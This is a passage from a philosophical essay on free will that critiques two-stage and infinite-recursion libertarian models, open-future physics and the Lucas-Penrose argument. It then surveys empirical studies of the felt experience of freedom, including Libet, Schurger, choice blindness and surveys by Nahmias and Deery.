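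The table example shows that an undetermined result can be someone's doing, but the man with the table was trying to do only one thing. Ted is trying both to keep his promise and to break it. Either result would be his, but nothing he does settles which one happens. Strawson also points out that each self-forming effort depends partly on the character Ted already has. The first such effort came from his genes and upbringing, perhaps with some chance added.

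### Chance first, then choice

Another way to reduce the role of luck is to have chance operate before the choice. Hashim and Srikanth (2015), in *The concept of free will as an infinite metatheoretic recursion*, trace this idea to the American philosopher William James. In a two-stage model, an undetermined process first produces several options, which is the "free" part, and the person's will then selects among them.

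For example, suppose Ted thinks of beer whenever he is thirsty, and there is a 30 per cent chance that he also thinks of water. His doctor has warned him about his drinking, so he chooses water whenever it occurs to him. If God replayed the afternoon many times, Ted would drink water in about 30 per cent of the runs. But his choice would always suit his character and the options he had thought of, and no random event could occur between his reasons and his decision.

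The model therefore handles the luck objection better than Kane's does, but it puts freedom and control at different stages of the choice. All the uncertainty about what Ted will drink, roughly 0.88 bits, comes from whether he thinks of water, which he doesn't control. Once he has the options in mind, his character determines his choice, and anyone who accepts the consequence argument will say that he could not have chosen differently. A defender could reply that Ted can reject his first ideas and wait for others. This gives him more options, but each time he waits or stops because of his character or because of chance.

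### Is the future open everywhere?

All these theories seem to assume that the world is mostly deterministic, with occasional chance events. Philosophers then argue about where in a decision those events should occur. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) reject this picture and argue that physical systems are always slightly indefinite, so the present state of a complicated system such as a brain never determines its future.

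Describing a ball's exact position would usually take infinitely many decimal places. Following the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, Potter and colleagues argue that a finite region of space can't contain infinite information, so the digits must run out somewhere. In a chaotic system, the missing digits would eventually affect the outcome. Potter and colleagues cite simulations of three black holes in which the outcome depended on details smaller than the Planck length. They think brains are also chaotic, and note that a large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second. In their view, the openness comes from countless small events together. They doubt that one stray ion, or even the firing of one neuron, could usually change a mammal's decision.

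If they are right, nobody needs to search for a gap in the laws that would allow freedom. They want to know where the control comes from. Many things could happen in Ted's body when he stands up, and he has to prevent nearly all of them to reach the fridge.

A simple calculation shows how control can work in an open world. Suppose random jolts push Ted about 1 centimetre to the left or right at every step. After 100 steps without correction, he would typically be about 10 centimetres off course. If he corrects half of his accumulated error at each step, he will typically be only about 1.2 centimetres off, however long he walks. The jolts are as random as before, but his corrections keep them from determining where he ends up. Potter and colleagues argue that organisms are free to steer themselves in such ways because the low-level laws leave enough undetermined for the organisation of the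 whole to make a difference.

Their physics is less settled than they suggest. They treat Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as proof that particles lack exact positions and momenta, but in Bohm's deterministic theory, which makes the standard predictions, every particle has an exact position. Their argument about digits also needs the assumption that no rule determines the missing digits, because a shortage of digits alone doesn't leave the future open. As they note, a computer that simulates chaotic weather with a limited number of digits gives the same result every time.

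Their question about control is a good one, but error correction is only part of the answer. A thermostat also keeps a room near its target temperature despite random draughts. And the calculation took Ted's destination for granted. His skill at walking straight doesn't explain why he goes for the beer or the penalty kick when he is torn between them. Potter and colleagues leave the luck objection to a companion paper.

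Ohmura and colleagues offer a mathematical model of where an agent's goals come from. It has two levels, which we can write in simplified form as

x(t+1) = p(x(t), c(t)),

c(t+1) = P(c(t)).

Here x describes the body and its surroundings, and c encodes the goals that the body tries to satisfy. The law P changes the goals and plays the role of "I". Because P doesn't take x as an input, the lower level alone can't explain what the system does. But both p and P are fixed functions, so the two levels together have exactly one future from any starting point. A heating system has the same structure if a timer changes the thermostat's setting. The paper accurately calls its position "agent determinism". The model isn't a third option between determinism and chance, though it may describe a kind of agent that a compatibilist would call free. It also leaves unclear how experience could change the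 goals, since x never affects c.

### A law above the laws of physics

Someone who thinks that no physical law leaves room for control may look outside physics. Nayakar and Srikanth did so in a series of papers, the last of them by Srikanth and Hanaan Hashim. They start from the claim that neither a deterministic nor a probabilistic law is compatible with libertarian free will. In Nayakar and Srikanth's 2014 version, an agent acts freely only if

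ψ(t+1) ≠ L(ψ(t)),

so that what the agent's body does departs from the base law L. The departure isn't random, because it depends on the agent's will. The will belongs to a larger world, which contains minds as well as bodies, and a higher law may govern it there.

They took this idea from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. The sentence "This sentence is false" is true if it is false, and false if it is true. Tarski showed that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because one could then construct such a sentence in it. One can define truth for that language only in a richer one, called a metalanguage. In 2010, Nayakar and Srikanth separated two levels in a similar way. They count an action as free-willed if the past physical history of the universe doesn't completely determine it and it depends explicitly on mental variables that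 physics leaves out. The action is then free with respect to physics, the lower level, but controlled by the mental variables at the higher level.

Hashim and Srikanth express the first step as

x₀ = λ₁(P₀).

P₀ contains the physical odds of Ted's options, x₀ is what he does, and λ₁ is his will, a function that maps the odds to an act. Suppose P₀ includes a 64 per cent chance that he fetches a beer. If Ted makes no effort, he fetches one with that probability. If he exerts a will to abstain, λ₁ maps any odds to staying on the sofa.

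This looks like a way out of the dilemma, but the function λ₁ always gives the same result for the same odds. If Ted simply has an abstinent will, then his will and the odds together determine his act. Schopenhauer made the same complaint when he wrote that a man can do what he wants but can't will what he wants. So Hashim and Srikanth let Ted choose his will as well:

λ₁ = λ₂(P₁).

P₁ gives the odds of his having one will or another, and λ₂ is a deeper part of his character that selects between them.

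| What needs settling | Odds at that level | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Ted fetches a beer | 64% beer, 36% sofa (P₀) | His will, λ₁ |
| Whether his will is indulgent or abstinent | 70% indulgent, 30% abstinent (P₁) | His wish to be healthy, λ₂ |
| Whether health or pleasure matters more to him | Some further odds (P₂) | Something deeper, λ₃ |

Putting the first two steps together gives

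x₀ = [λ₂(P₁)](P₀).

The dilemma now applies to λ₂. If Ted's wish to be healthy is a fixed fact about him, it determines his will, and his will determines his act. If he has the wish by chance, he stays on the sofa by chance. A third level would select λ₂, and the same question would arise about that level. In general, λₙ₋₁ = λₙ(Pₙ₋₁), and however large n is, the whole arrangement is still a function from certain inputs to one act. Hashim and Srikanth admit that the problem "does not disappear" at any finite level but "is merely postponed".

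They conclude that a free agent must have infinitely many levels. However far one traces the causes of an act, some departure from the laws at that level can be explained only at the next level up. Nayakar and Srikanth had already distinguished relative free will, which is freedom to depart from the laws up to some level, from absolute free will, which has no last level.

In the later paper, a choice starts as a "prime intent" at the infinite end and passes down through the levels until it becomes an act. Preferences at lower levels may distort it on the way. Hashim and Srikanth measure free will by the correlation between the prime intent and the act, which runs from −1 to 1. They hold that higher animals have freedom at every level but not free will, because animals lack the reason needed to recognise the prime intent and hold to it. The usual correlation coefficient is undefined for the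 saint, because it requires both quantities to vary and she always intends to give and does.

### Does an infinite series supply control?

Strawson describes almost the same series and draws the opposite conclusion. If true responsibility requires Ted to have chosen the character he acts from, he must have chosen it using principles he already had, such as his preferences and ideals. He must also have chosen those principles, using still earlier ones. Strawson thinks nobody could complete this series, because it would need both a beginning and an end.

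Hashim and Srikanth have a partial answer. Their levels are ordered by depth rather than in time. If Alice gives Bob a present, her will to give it may depend on a trait of wanting to help him, and that trait on a wish for good things to happen to people she likes. She doesn't need an infinite past to choose these. Hashim and Srikanth suggest that a free choice completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, which philosophers call a supertask. Infinite series can have finite sums, so this isn't obviously contradictory. But Hashim and Srikanth concede that a finite brain can't contain a physical counterpart of every level, and Alice's reasons seem to run out after three or four levels.

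Even if we grant the infinite series, it doesn't settle what anyone does. Suppose that at every level Ted's will follows the level above. He fetches the beer if he wants to, he wants to if he wants to want to, and so on without end. A series in which every level favours fetching the beer obeys this rule, but so does one in which every level favours staying on the sofa. In both, the level above completely explains each level, but nothing in either series explains why Ted has the first and not the second. If chance determines which he has, his act is a matter of chance, and if his nature determines it, he didn't choose his nature.

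Hashim and Srikanth partly avoid this difficulty by putting a prime intent at the infinite end, which gives the series a source. But we can still ask whether anything determines the prime intent. They connect it closely with reason, and they call the resulting free will "rationalist-compatibilist". If Ted is free because reason guides his acts, a compatibilist can agree without adding any levels. The infinite series was supposed to give libertarians something more than this, but it is hard to see what it adds.

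Strawson's own conclusion depends on a demanding idea of responsibility, the kind that would make it intelligible for God to punish people justly with eternal torment in hell. He grants that people also have a strong tendency to think that awareness of one's options is enough for responsibility, wherever one's character came from. Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* builds on a similar observation. It argues that common sense seems both to support and to contradict the requirement that people create themselves, and that this ambivalence makes Strawson's argument unpersuasive. If we drop the self-creation requirement, the regress doesn't start, and no infinite series is needed to complete it.

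### Is free will like truth?

Tarski proved that a language of the relevant kind can't define its own truth, and his proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. The dilemma about free will contains no such sentence. Its question is whether anything settles a choice, and a person can ask that without contradiction in a single language that covers both bodies and minds.

Another difference is that a higher law is supposed to change what Ted's body does, while a metalanguage only describes the sentences of a simpler language. Saying in a metalanguage that "Snow is white" is true doesn't change the snow. One metalanguage is also enough for Tarski's method to define what it is for "Snow is white" to be true, whereas each new level in the theory of free will leaves the original problem unsolved.

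A video game is a closer comparison. The rules of the game don't determine where a character walks, because a player outside the game presses the keys. The character's path is free relative to the rules, but somebody in the larger world controls it. A second computer could also press the keys, though, so being open at one level and controlled from another is too common to be free will. Nayakar and Srikanth suggest that the hidden variables of a deterministic quantum theory might belong to the first higher level, in which case particles would seem to have free will too. Hashim and Srikanth reply that hidden variables reproduce the physical probabilities, while the will departs from them, and that hidden variables go only one level deep. The first difference is real, but the second supports their reply only if additional levels add control.

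### Uncomputable choices and the argument against machines

Nayakar and Srikanth also needed a way to distinguish the levels, and they took one from the theory of computation. No ordinary computer can solve the halting problem. A hypothetical computer with an extra device, called an oracle, could answer every halting question about ordinary programs. But computers with that oracle have a harder halting problem of their own, which requires a stronger oracle, and so on. Nayakar and Srikanth match each higher law to a higher level in this series, so that free choice is "infinitely" uncomputable.

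Hashim and Srikanth had earlier rejected uncomputability as an account of free will, in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, written with a colleague, because it captures only unpredictability. Later the same year, *Uncomputability and free will* described free will as "uncomputable determinism". They also changed which levels are harder to compute. In 2014 these were the deeper levels, while in 2015 the prime intent is computable and the choice becomes harder to compute as it descends towards the act. They defend the link between causes and computation by suggesting that, if the results of the causal levels were computable, the universe would not have needed to exist physically to work them out. This defence assumes that the universe exists to perform the calculation.

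The uncomputability could not lie in Ted's actual decisions anyway, since he makes only finitely many and some program could simply print them all.

Nayakar and Srikanth infer that no machine can reproduce free choice. They support this with an argument made famous by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, and so can't be machines running such a system. Nayakar and Srikanth answer three standard objections.

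The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that people know only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. Nayakar and Srikanth imagine a crowd in which each person tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, assumes that humans are consistent. If humans are in fact consistent, about half the crowd will assume correctly and accept the statement. Nayakar and Srikanth argue that the objection must be wrong, because the mind's power surely can't depend on a coin. But those people have only guessed correctly, and a machine could also toss a coin and add the same assumption to its program.

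Paul Benacerraf objected that people may be unable to construct the Gödel statement for something as complicated as themselves. Nayakar and Srikanth dismiss this as a practical limit, like fatigue. But a person might be a machine without being able, even in principle, to find out which one.

C. H. Whiteley proposed that people have blind spots of their own, such as "X cannot consistently believe this statement", where X is the person considering it. Nayakar and Srikanth imagine that a friend explains the problem to X, who then grasps from a higher level that the statement is true while still disbelieving it at the lower one. They concede that someone could build a machine with both levels, and that this machine would have a new blind spot. They reply that X would see past that one too, and every later one, since otherwise we would call X a kind of zombie. This reply assumes that people can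 always do this, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

The diagonal argument against general predictors doesn't support the view that a choice can be neither determined nor random. The agent that defies the prediction in that argument is itself a program, so defying a prediction doesn't show that an agent is something other than a program.

### What physics would have to give up

The earliest paper in the series is the most specific about physical consequences. In Nayakar and Srikanth's model of the constantly good person, the will controls how a superposition in the brain collapses. If three outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the will may bring about the first every time instead of in 36 per cent of cases, or the second every time instead of in 64 per cent. It can't bring about the third, which physics forbids. Over many choices, the results would depart from the Born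 rule, and energy would generally not be conserved on average.

Departures from the Born rule would also allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share pairs of particles and each measures one particle from every pair. Their results always match, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. In standard quantum mechanics, nothing Alice does to her particle changes Bob's odds. But if she could will her particle to give 0, Bob's would give 0 as well, and she could send him a message. Even if she could only raise the chance of a 0 to 60 per cent, Bob would expect about 600 zeros in 1,000 pairs instead of 500, and he could easily notice the difference. Nayakar and Srikanth accept that relativity would then be only approximately true.

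The third consequence is that the will could help a quantum computer quickly solve NP-complete problems, a large class of puzzles that have no known fast general method of solution, though their solutions are easy to check. Suppose we want to know if any setting of 100 switches will turn on a lamp. There are about 10³⁰ settings. A quantum computer could put all of them into a superposition, each paired with its result, and the will could then force the result "on". Since it can't force an outcome with an amplitude of zero, it would succeed only if some setting worked. This needs a much stronger will than the signalling does. If only one setting turns on the lamp, the Born rule gives the result "on" a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰, and the will must make it nearly certain.

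Nayakar and Srikanth suggest looking for subconscious tasks, such as recognising faces, that are quick for people but hard for computers. Software has since become very good at recognising faces, and nobody had shown that the task people perform is NP-complete in the first place.

They explain the lack of direct evidence by placing the effects inside single neurons, where noise would hide them. That is possible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, and the papers differ on whether it can be tested at all. The 2010 paper is optimistic, while *Uncomputability and free will* concludes that free will is "not scientifically falsifiable". Hashim and Srikanth again propose a test, which compares casual choices with deliberate ones to see whether the deliberate ones depart from the brain's normal odds. They admit that concentrating may itself change those odds.

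### The tethered flies

Nayakar and Srikanth found some encouragement in an experiment published in 2007 by Alexander Maye and colleagues, who tethered fruit flies in uniform white surroundings and recorded their attempts to turn. Turning did not change what the flies saw, so if a fly's brain only responded to its surroundings, its turns should have resembled random noise. Instead, the turns followed a Lévy-like pattern, in which many short intervals between turns are mixed with occasional very long ones.

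The experiment is good evidence that a fly's brain produces structured behaviour without prompting. Nayakar and Srikanth say this agrees with their model, in which the will makes behaviour depart from noise. But Maye and colleagues attributed the pattern to unstable, nonlinear activity in the fly's brain circuits, and a simple deterministic program can also generate irregular patterns. Nobody measured a quantum state in the flies or calculated what the Born rule predicted for their turns, so the experiment could not have revealed a departure from that rule. *Uncomputability and free will* even cites the study as an example of an ordinary physical explanation that a test of free will would have to rule out.

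Nayakar and Srikanth proposed playing soft music to the flies. They expected the pattern to stay the same if it came from random errors in the brain. Otherwise, music might change it by altering the flies' mood. But sound also affects nerve cells in ordinary ways, so a change would not show that the flies had a will.

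## Is the feeling of freedom an illusion if the concept is ill defined?

Ted comes back from the fridge with a beer and finds that he has missed the penalty kick. He feels sure he could have stayed on the sofa. Nayakar and Srikanth warn that such a feeling "may well be illusory" unless free will is well defined. The warning has some appeal, because it is hard to see how Ted could be right about having something nobody can define. But people who touched something and felt that it was hot were usually right, even thousands of years before physicists defined temperature.

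A definition can still help to show which feelings are mistaken. On a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. People needed thermometers, and some agreement about what they measured, to establish that the two are equally cold. So Nayakar and Srikanth are right if they mean only that we can't fully check the feeling of freedom until we know what would make it true, but it doesn't follow that the feeling is false.

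An experience is an illusion only if it presents things as they are not, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. We therefore need to know how the feeling of freedom presents Ted's choice.

### What might the feeling represent?

The feeling of freedom may not represent anything. Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, mention the view that itches and tickles are not about anything. If the feeling of freedom is like an itch in this way, it is neither accurate nor illusory, and "I could have stayed" is a belief that Ted adds to it. His description of the feeling should then depend heavily on what he already believes and on how someone questions him.

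The feeling might instead represent something impossible. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three straight beams that meet at right angles. Each corner looks possible, but no solid object could have all three. Ted may similarly feel both that nothing earlier fixed his choice and that he controlled it completely. If those can't both be true, his feeling is false whatever the laws of physics are. People would provide good evidence for this view if they described both parts without prompting and found that every consistent description left out part of the feeling. The view also needs a sound argument that the two parts conflict, and libertarians deny that there is one. If Ted felt only that the future was open, his feeling would be false in a deterministic world but could be true in an indeterministic one.

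A more modest possibility is that Ted feels only that nothing is blocking him and that he doesn't yet know what he will do. Both are usually true, even if determinism is true, since people often can't work out their own decisions in advance. They can also be false, as when Ted feels free to leave the room without knowing that his daughter has locked the door. If the feeling contains no more than this, it should weaken when people meet an obstacle or already know what they will do. People should also accept that they would have chosen differently only if they had wanted something different.

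Deery and Nahmias argue that if the feeling of freedom includes something that determinism rules out, and determinism is true, then people are under an illusion at almost every moment of their waking lives. They think this question matters more in some ways than the dispute about moral responsibility, because most philosophers agree that people could be responsible in several senses even if determinism is true.

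### What do people say it is like?

John Searle and John Stuart Mill examined their own experience of freedom and reported opposite things, though each thought he was describing everyone's experience. Searle finds a sense that he could be doing something else right now, with all other conditions the same. Mill asked himself in what sense he felt able to commit a murder, and found only that he would have done it if his desire had been stronger than his horror of it.

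Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspected that such reports reflect the philosophers' theories, so they surveyed 96 students who had not yet studied the free will problem. The students imagined making a tough decision and then thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise". For 62 per cent, this meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind, while for 35 per cent it meant that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same. In a smaller survey, 33 people imagined missing a short putt and thinking that they could have made it. Only 24 per cent meant that they could have made it under exactly the same conditions.

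Both surveys asked about decisions or putts that were already over. To study a choice as it happened, the researchers had twelve people think aloud while choosing one of three apartments. They mentioned things like hardwood floors and the distance to campus, then picked an apartment. Nobody described a self that stepped in to settle an otherwise undetermined choice. This is weak evidence that they had no such experience, because people may not mention what they take for granted, and most of the participants found the decision easy.

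An older study illustrates the opposite risk. In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published reports from six trained observers, including herself, who chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials. Many of the reports sound passive, such as one in which the observer "accepted rather than chose" a drink. Some observers then felt that their reports were missing something, and after instructions to watch for it, they began to describe an experience of "Self-activity". Wells compared them to beginners at a microscope who have to learn what to look for. But the training may have created the experience they reported, whereas an object on a slide is there whether or not anyone notices it.

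Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, doubted that the students' answers showed what choosing feels like. A hard decision can express a commitment. Martin Luther, for example, might have said that he would have chosen differently only if his reasons had been different, and still have felt that the choice was up to him. The researchers therefore used simple decisions, some of which participants actually made during the study.

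Participants first rated their agreement with a statement about their choice, such as that they felt they could steer a sled down either of two paths. Those who agreed then learned about determinism, under the neutral name "causal completeness", from examples that included a volcanic eruption and Barack Obama's choice of a running mate. Those who passed a short test rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that determinism conflicted with what they had reported.

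| What participants had reported | Number of people | Average agreement that determinism conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to steer a sled left or right (imagined) | 27 | 4.93 |
| Having been able to steer the other way years ago (imagined) | 45 | 5.24 |
| Feeling able to give to either of two tree charities (imagined) | 35 | 5.60 |
| The same, with real money | 37 | 5.78 |
| Feeling able to give real money to trees or to children with cancer | 40 | 5.85 |
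| Feeling able to press either of two buttons | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button would pay a bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

People consistently judged that determinism conflicted with the ability to choose that they had felt, but not with their ignorance about the bonus. Deery and colleagues conclude that this feeling is more than a feeling of not knowing the future, though they don't conclude that the future really is open.

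The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude from the averages. In the charity and button studies, participants rated whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently" if determinism was true. Someone could agree because they had just accepted an argument about determinism, even if nothing in their experience of choosing suggested it. The first sled question addressed the experience more directly, because it was about whether something was mistaken in how the decision felt. Its average was the lowest of the six questions about ability, although it also concerned a different decision.

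Honma and Inarimori (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, also argue that learning about determinism may change how people remember the feeling. They add that the comparison with the buttons doesn't test the claim that ignorance explains the feeling. Philosophers who make that claim mean that people don't know which button they will *choose*, but participants said they didn't know which button would pay.

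Their remaining worry is that people could pass the test without understanding determinism. The test had two true-or-false questions, and anyone who got one wrong received an explanation and a second try at a similar question. A person who guessed every time would have a 3/4 chance of passing each question and a 9/16 chance, or about 56 per cent, of passing both. Only about 21 per cent of participants got the first question wrong initially, so most were probably not guessing. But in a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, about 95 per cent of one group who had passed a basic test still agreed with at least one statement wrongly implying that beliefs and desires have no effect in a deterministic world. If Deery's participants thought the same, they may have been rejecting a world in which their beliefs and desires had no effect.

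In the 1980s the psychologist Malcolm Westcott asked people how free they felt in seven kinds of situation. They gave high ratings to working towards a long-term goal and to using a skill, and the lowest rating to deciding between two important and apparently equal options. Wells's observers also reported feeling less in control when two drinks attracted them equally. Libertarians such as Kane treat such torn decisions as the central cases of free will because their outcomes might be undetermined. If the feeling of freedom detected undetermined outcomes, it should be strongest in these decisions.

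Westcott's results also count against the modest view. If not knowing what we will do produced the feeling of freedom, people who are torn should feel freest, because they know least about what they will do. Feeling free seems to depend more on whether anything is in the way, and in a torn decision each option gets in the way of the other. The saint, who knows that she will give the beggar money, may feel entirely free as she does it.

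### Could introspection settle the question?

The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks that people who find determinism at odds with their experience are making a mistake about it. As Deery and Nahmias explain, he distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

- My experience does not present my choice as determined by what came before.
- My experience presents my choice as not determined by what came before.

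Ted can confirm by paying attention that he doesn't feel the state of the world in 1900 pushing him towards the fridge. But it doesn't follow that his experience shows his choice had no such cause, just as a photograph that doesn't show who took it doesn't show that nobody took it.

*Is Free Will an Illusion?* quotes the psychologist John Bargh, who calls the feeling of free will an illusion like the sun's apparent movement across the sky. The comparison may support Horgan instead. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe told Ludwig Wittgenstein that people had thought the sun went round the earth because it looked that way. Wittgenstein asked what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth were turning. It would have looked the same, so the error was in what people inferred from what they saw. Ted's experience might likewise be the same whether or not the past fixed his choice.

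Horgan adds that asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism can distort the answer. In ordinary life we call people free unless someone is threatening them or they can't resist an addiction. When a philosopher asks about determinism, we tend to apply a much stricter standard, which we may then read into our experience without noticing. Horgan and Timmons's *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will* sets out several problems with studying the experience by introspection.

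Deery and colleagues reply that people's judgements about their experience are at least some evidence of what it is like, so Horgan needs a positive reason to think that people systematically misread it. They also suggest that a judgement can change the experience, so a person who has long believed that their choices are undetermined may come to experience them as undetermined.

Horgan's two explanations provide some of the positive reason they ask for. His case is also plausible because the disputed content is so elaborate. For someone to feel that they could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, their experience would have to represent the whole past, the laws of nature, and a different future following from both. Honma and Inarimori compare this with tasting coffee. Most people can tell that they are drinking coffee and not apple juice, but they can't reliably describe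 the details of its flavour, and some of the details they report may not be in the experience.

But if introspection can't show that the feeling of freedom conflicts with determinism, as Horgan argues, it can't show that the two are compatible either. He therefore needs other support for his compatibilist reading, and he finds some of it in how people apply the word "free" in ordinary cases.

Deery's own theory, adapted from the philosopher David Chalmers's account of colour, allows the feeling of freedom to be false in one way and true in another. An apple looks as if simple redness were spread over its surface, but according to physics it has no such property. Chalmers thinks the experience is still accurate by a lower, everyday standard, because the apple has whatever property normally causes things to look red. Similarly, Ted's feeling might present an ideal kind of freedom that would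 require indeterminism, yet be accurate by the lower standard if he has whatever abilities normally cause that feeling in people who choose.

This weaker standard, which counts a feeling as accurate when its normal cause is present, avoids calling everyone deluded, but it is very easy to meet. If draughts normally cause people to feel a ghostly presence in old houses, that feeling would be accurate whenever there was a draught. We accept the weaker standard for colour because the property that makes apples look red is close enough to what people wanted from redness, such as a way to tell ripe apples from unripe ones. Deery would need to show that the abilities behind the feeling of freedom are close enough to what people wanted from freedom, and that brings back the dispute between compatibilists and libertarians.

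The evidence so far fits the modest view best, if we put less weight on not knowing and more on the absence of obstacles. People may add the belief that nothing earlier fixed the choice when they are asked to think about determinism. The view that the feeling represents an impossible combination has hardly been tested, because the surveys of felt ability didn't ask people whether they also felt they were the complete source of their choices.

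### Why would people feel free anyway?

In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza argued that people think they are free because they are aware of their desires but not of what causes them. He imagined a thrown stone that becomes conscious in flight. It knows that it is trying to keep moving but not that someone threw it, so it believes that it moves only because it wants to. He also mentioned a drunk man who believes he is speaking freely when he says things he will later wish he had kept to himself.

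Spinoza's explanation seems incomplete, because ignorance of causes doesn't always produce the feeling of freedom. Ted the alcoholic is aware of his craving and may have no idea what causes it, but he doesn't feel free when it drives him to the fridge. Knowing some of the causes doesn't always remove the feeling either. If Ted on the sofa learns that salty crisps made him thirsty, he can still feel free to stay where he is.

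Ignorance also fails to explain why people feel freer than they think others are. If ignorance made a future look open, other people's futures should look more open than our own, since we know less about what they are thinking. *People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) reports four experiments that found the opposite. Participants considered their own pasts and futures less predictable in advance than those of their peers. They also saw more possible paths in their own futures, including bad ones, which makes it less likely that they were just flattering themselves. They thought desires and intentions would guide their own behaviour more than their peers' behaviour, which they attributed more to things like personality and history. These beliefs can't all be right, because the members of a group can't all have more open futures than the group's average.

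In a blog post of the same title, Bownds (2011) quotes Pronin and Kugler's explanation that people rely heavily on their own introspections but not on those of others. This accounts for the difference between Ted and his friends but doesn't explain why introspection makes Ted's future look open.

In a series of essays in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed asking what process in the brain makes people wonder whether they have free will, instead of asking whether they have it. A good answer would describe the process step by step, in enough detail that nothing puzzling remained. His own answer begins with planning. A planner has to list the actions it could take and work out where each would lead before it can pick one, so it must treat every action on the list as possible, including those it will reject. Yudkowsky suggests that the sense of "could" is what labelling actions as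 possible feels like from the inside.

Deery developed a similar explanation from research on how people imagine the future. Suppose Ted's choice is c and its result is f(c). To decide, he has to work out both

f(get up) = beer, but no penalty kick

f(stay) = penalty kick, but still thirsty.

Ted treats his choice, c, as something he can set to either value and ignores whatever might determine it. A scientist describing Ted from outside could add an equation, c = g(past), which allows c only one value. The two methods seem to conflict when Ted considers them together, but they describe the same choice for different purposes. Deery and Nahmias quote Ismael, who compares them to seeing a building from close up and from far away.

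This explains Pronin and Kugler's results better than ignorance does. Ted treats his own actions as open because he has to choose them. He only has to predict his friends' actions, so he looks for their causes. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since the experiments did not measure how participants were planning.

If it is correct, it weakens the libertarian's appeal to experience. The libertarian C. A. Campbell argued that we should accept the impression of open possibilities unless we have good reason to doubt it, and O'Connor has compared doubting it to doubting our senses. But suppose that planning produces the feeling whether or not determinism is true:

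Pr(feeling | determinism) = Pr(feeling | indeterminism).

If the feeling of freedom is equally likely whether or not determinism is true, then by Bayes' theorem, having it gives Ted no reason to change his mind about determinism. Seeing a beer is different because the explanation of why Ted sees it normally includes the beer, while explaining his feeling of freedom by how he plans doesn't require any undetermined event.

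A feeling can have a complete explanation and still be true. The nerves in Ted's hand explain why the stove feels hot, and the stove is hot. Yudkowsky's proposal also leaves some questions about free will open. The consequence argument, for example, doesn't depend on the feeling of freedom, because it starts from claims about the past and the laws of nature. A compatibilist can use the planning account to explain what Ted means by "could", but still has to show that this is the sense that matters.

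### How reliable is introspection?

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and then asked participants to explain why they had picked the one in front of them. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure known as choice blindness. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as liking the earrings when the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any.

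The experiment shows that people can sincerely invent reasons for a choice, so Ted's account of why he got up is weaker evidence of control than it seems to him. But it tested only what people said after choosing. They may still have had reasons when they picked a photograph, and they may have been able to pick the other one. The choice also mattered little to them, and people might notice a swap more often when the choice is important.

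The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues tested how accurately people know when they decide. In their 1983 experiment, which Honma and Inarimori describe, six participants flexed their fingers or wrists while watching a clock that completed a turn every 2.56 seconds. They reported the clock's position when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential. On average, it began 500 to 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported awareness, so the awareness came about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

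Many people concluded that the brain decides first and the person finds out later. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, argues more carefully that if events happen in the order Libet described, people may still act freely in some sense, but not in the way they experience it. That would be a problem if people feel that their conscious wish starts the process. It would not show that a feeling of having alternatives is false, since Libet didn't ask about alternatives. His participants also didn't weigh reasons, and Libet himself distinguished the urge to act now from deliberation. Honma and Inarimori make a similar point about later studies by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, in which people chose between two buttons or between adding and subtracting.

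Later work has also raised doubts about the readiness potential. In 2010 Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller found that the electrical signals before people decided to move were no stronger than those before they decided not to. The researchers concluded that the signals did not specifically reflect preparation to move. This removes an important reason for thinking that the brain had already decided. It doesn't show that conscious decisions start movements, or that people report the time of their decisions correctly.

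Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that much of the build-up comes from the way researchers average the recordings. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person who has no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when the activity crosses a threshold. If we line up many recordings at the crossing and average the activity before it, we get a smooth rise, even though the person had made no decision when the rise began. In the same way, if a river's level changes at random and we average its level over the days before each flood, the average rises as the flood approaches.

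When the researchers told people to move as soon as they heard an unexpected click, the fastest responses tended to follow a slow build-up, as the model predicts. The model makes Libet's results less threatening to the belief that people decide consciously, but it doesn't support the belief that they control the exact timing, because random activity largely determines when they move. The model also describes movements that people had no reason to make at any particular moment, so it may not apply to Ted's decision about the beer or the saint's decision to give.

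### Can people sense an infinite series of causes?

Hashim and Srikanth explain the feeling very differently. They think a free choice has an endless series of deeper causes within the agent, and suggest that when people look inward and feel free, "it is this infinitude that we grasp intuitively". If so, the feeling would be an accurate perception of something that ordinary physics leaves out.

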